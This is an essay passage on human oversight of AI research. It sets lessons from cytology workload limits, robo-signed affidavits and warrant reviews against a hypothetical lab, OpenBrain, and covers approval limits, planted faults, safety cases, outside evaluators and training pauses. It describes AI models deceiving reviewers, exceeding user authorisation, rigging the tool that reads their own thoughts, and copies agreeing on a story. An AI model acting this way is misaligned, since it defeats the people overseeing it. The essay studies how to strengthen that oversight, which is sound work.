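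It is hard to tell how much the limit itself has helped, because the same law introduced other quality controls. Regulators enforced the new rules, closing ten laboratories as a threat to public health between 1992 and 1994, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, according to the CDC, the federal public health agency. Critics thought the law would make tests more expensive, and Reason feared that it might reverse a long fall in deaths from cervical cancer. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, argued that almost any lower limit would be an improvement but that changing the numbers would not be enough. A limit also depends on honest records. In 2024, inspectors faulted one laboratory for having no procedure to record how many slides its staff examined or how long they took.

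Software now picks out the parts of a slide that most need human review, which complicates the counting. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* explains that a slide counts as half if the technician looks only at those parts and finds nothing abnormal. If she does find something, she must examine the whole slide, and it counts as one and a half. A technician who found nothing abnormal all day could therefore pass 200 slides.

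### A limit on approvals at OpenBrain

Suppose OpenBrain requires a person to approve every change to its next model, and lets each of the silo's 200 researchers approve at most four a day. That gives them two hours for each change and allows 800 approvals a day. If colleagues re-examine a tenth of the approved changes, and each re-examination counts towards their own limit of four, the number of approvals falls to 727 a day. The Wadsworth Center (2016) proposed counting re-examined slides towards the reviewer's limit in the same way.

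If the agents propose 2,000 changes a day, the review queue grows by almost 1,300 a day and reaches about 38,000 after a month. Using more agents to propose changes would only lengthen the queue, so OpenBrain would do better to use them to decide which changes are worth a reviewer's two hours. Two hours may be too little, since searching the training data for test questions could take a day. At one approval per researcher per day, the company could adopt at most 200 changes a day.

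How OpenBrain counts AI help could matter as much as the limit itself. Suppose an AI monitor picks out the doubtful parts of each change, so that four in five changes need only a partial check. If OpenBrain counts these changes as laboratories count slides, the average change counts as 0.7 of a change towards the limit, and the same 200 people could approve 1,143 changes a day without any re-examination. This is reasonable if the monitor picks out the right parts. A laboratory can test its software on slides that experts have read in full, but OpenBrain has few such examples for research that is new to everyone.

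A limit on how many reviews one person can do in a day would have forced the bank employees who signed 400 affidavits a day to slow down, or their employers to hire more of them. It would not have affected the Utah judges, who typically had four or five applications a day and still spent about three minutes on each. A limit gives reviewers time to read, but those with other duties may spend that time on something else.

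The limit on smears applies to every American laboratory, and a technician who works at more than one has a single limit across all of them. A careful laboratory therefore doesn't lose business to a rival whose staff read 300 slides a day. OpenBrain, however, would be accepting a similar limit on its reviewers while its competitor DeepCent had none.

### Testing reviewers and holding them responsible

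The 1988 law also led to proposals for testing technicians and retraining those who failed, according to *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992). But people concentrate when they know they are being tested, so a test does not show how they normally work. Airports avoid this problem by mixing fictitious images of weapons with the images of real bags on screeners' monitors.

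OpenBrain could plant 20 reports in which test questions had leaked into the training data. A reviewer who approves reports without checking them would pass all 20, and her manager would know within days. Even a reviewer who catches only half of such faults has just a 3 per cent chance of missing five in a row. Planted faults also help because they give reviewers something to find, and a reviewer who has found nothing wrong for weeks has an understandable reason to check less.

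As with tests of AI monitors, however, the staff can plant only faults they already know about. A researcher who has learned to search for leaked questions might find all 20 and still miss a new kind of fault, unlike any in the test. If OpenBrain asked its agents to invent less familiar faults, it would also be teaching them which ones its reviewers miss. OpenBrain would also have to withdraw every planted result before another agent built on it.

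Another approach is to make reviewers answer personally for what they approve. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the chief executives of American listed companies certify their accounts. But liability can also give reviewers a reason not to look at the work themselves. According to a CAP Today article on Pap smear lawsuits, a pathologist who has not looked at a slide herself will generally not be held liable for misreading it. She can still be liable for a technician's negligence or for poor supervision.

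Liability also works only if a victim can prove what went wrong. A woman whose cancer the laboratory missed can have another expert examine the old slide. At OpenBrain, people might never connect a failure in Agent-5 to a result approved months earlier, and in the race ending no courts survive. Penalties that arrive sooner would work better. OpenAI proposes to hold the managers in charge of a training run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. This could help if the same reviews don't reward them more for finishing on time.

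Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, ignore their output and stop them. It specifically mentions automation bias. After a postponement in July 2026, the requirement starts in December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The requirement would probably not apply to OpenBrain's laboratory, because the Act exempts research on a system that a company has not yet sold or put into service, and its list of high-risk uses does not include AI research.

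In 2022 Ben Green, who studies technology policy, wrote about governments' use of algorithms and argued that people often cannot do the oversight such rules require. He worried that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts the blame to the official who was supposed to catch the fault. He thought that before using a system, an agency should have to show that people can oversee it. A defender of the rules could reply that weak oversight still catches some errors, and that a legal duty helps a worried reviewer resist a manager who wants her to sign off.

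The reply is convincing when the reviewer can understand the work but lacks the power to stop it. It is much less convincing for the officials who approve Agent-5's recommendations in 2028, because they cannot check the advice. Their approval mainly makes the system look supervised.

### Safety cases before training continues

AI 2027 doesn't require a signature for each of OpenBrain's experiments, but OpenAI has been introducing such requirements since September 2026. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that a company should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before it continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases.

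Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior managers review the document, and each of them can veto the run. If each would independently notice half of the serious faults, three of them would together notice 87.5 per cent. But if each assumes that the other two have read it carefully, the three could notice fewer faults than one manager reviewing it alone. Boeing's chief engineer similarly relied on what his engineers told him when he approved the redesign of MCAS.

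The guidelines also require a training run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert in time. This may help overworked reviewers more than the vetoes do. At OpenBrain, work continues unless somebody proves that it is dangerous, so a reviewer who is too busy to respond has in effect approved it. Under OpenAI's rule, she would have to respond to keep the run going, though she could still dismiss the alert without investigating.

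OpenAI has also built a system called Control Room, which can stop a model within 35 seconds. According to the Russian outlet The Insider (*OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*), any research task in which a model acts as an agent must now have an approved safety case. If reviewers had to read a new case for every task, they would soon be in the same position as the bank employees. If one case covers thousands of similar tasks, they can read it properly, but they have to trust that the tasks are similar.

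OpenAI admits that it cannot yet make these documents as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi calls the full list a good aspiration but doubts that completing it would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*). By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before public release (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

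Some evidence suggests that these reviews can end in refusal. OpenAI says that its requirements slow its releases, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more willing to go beyond what users had authorised. But these tests examined the behaviour of a finished model, so they are less informative about whether anyone checked the research that went into it.

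### Outside evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its employees. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works in cybersecurity, objects that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. In his experience, auditors of large organisations find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

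Krell is right that six people cannot read everything. Anthropic's busiest internal platform alone runs about 30,000 agents at once, or 5,000 for each evaluator. But the six could still find out whether serious omissions are common in the agents' summaries by checking a random sample of 60. At three days for each summary, this would take them 30 working days. They would need to draw the sample themselves and see the work behind each summary.

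OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will examine. For example, METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo will have a team of six at the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi objects that the evaluators cannot read Slack, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety practices.

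The agreements also bar Apollo from publishing something an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. These are better terms than the FAA had with Boeing on the 737 MAX, because readers will at least know that something is missing.

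Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account. If staff are afraid to speak, evaluators could miss what they know, even with excellent access to documents.

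Funding is another difficulty, since the companies are the obvious source of money for the work. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. A much larger team of evaluators would probably need another source of funds.

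### A slower pace

OpenAI warned in September that people may struggle to monitor or direct AI research as AI systems do more of it, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law to slow this process by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

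Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, according to the Greek news site InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that more than 100 staff are moving to safety work. If many of them check research, the move could add more to Anthropic's review capacity than the delay does. The company's shares rose about 9 per cent that day, so investors did not seem to mind.

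In AI 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-4 in September and Agent-5 in November. A wait of 60 to 90 days would roughly double the time between them. But Agent-3 could continue its research during the wait, so the queue of unchecked results would keep growing. The wait would mostly help people examine Agent-4 itself. Two months would be long enough to bring in outside researchers and question frozen copies, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. The wait would achieve little if OpenBrain only repeated the tests that Agent-4 already recognises.

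OpenAI's leaders made a different proposal within hours of Amodei's. They want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). To pass the first limit, a company would have to meet criteria focused on whether people can still monitor the model. These criteria address work that extra time alone would not help people understand. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published measurements of its own models.

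Representative Greg Casar wants to go much further and has proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

### Where AI research differs

Outsiders who were harmed, their lawyers, or journalists exposed many of the human failures. Women developed cancer after their tests came back clear, homeowners' lawyers questioned the people who had signed the affidavits, and a patient complained about his bill. OpenBrain keeps its newest systems secret, and by the time a flaw in Agent-4's goals harms anyone, it is too late to complain. Human organisations can also hide their failures for a long time. Most Utah suspects never learn how long a judge spent on their warrant, and researchers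 found out only because the court's software had recorded the times. An AI company could keep similar records of its reviewers and let outsiders see them.

Copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Three independent reviewers who each miss a tenth of the faults would together miss only one in 1,000, but three copies that miss the same tenth would still miss one in ten. People share mistakes too, particularly when they have the same quotas and forms, and regulators found weak controls at all 14 mortgage servicers they examined. But the Utah judges varied a good deal even within one district, so a second judge would probably have caught some of what the first missed. OpenBrain could get a little of this variety by using monitors that another company had trained. One advantage of shared mistakes is that somebody who finds a fault in one copy's work knows what to look for in the work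 of the others.

A bad result in AI research can make later errors harder to catch, whereas a misread smear doesn't make the laboratory worse at reading the next one. If OpenBrain approves a flawed method for training Agent-4 to be honest, Agent-4 may then help design the tests for Agent-5. In engineering, the FAA's misunderstanding of MCAS carried over into the pilots' manual, but the error stayed within one model of aircraft, which the FAA could ground. OpenAI's guidelines are meant to allow this kind of repair by having companies trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or scoring another model's answers. This should work well if somebody discovers the problem before the next model is in charge of looking for it.

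The party under review may also be trying to deceive the reviewer. People often do this. For example, the police officers who applied for the warrant to search Breonna Taylor's home lied to the judge. But they could not rebuild the judge's computer to confirm their story, and Agent-5 does something close to that when it designs the tool for reading its own thoughts. A limit on approvals would give OpenBrain's staff more time with that tool, and planted faults would show whether they were using it carefully. Neither safeguard would reveal that the tool gave false answers about Agent-5.

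Questioning the copies separately is more likely to work. Detectives do this with suspects who haven't had a chance to agree on a story, and the outside researchers in the slowdown ending use it to catch Agent-4 lying. Agent-5 would be harder to catch this way if every copy had worked out in advance what to say.
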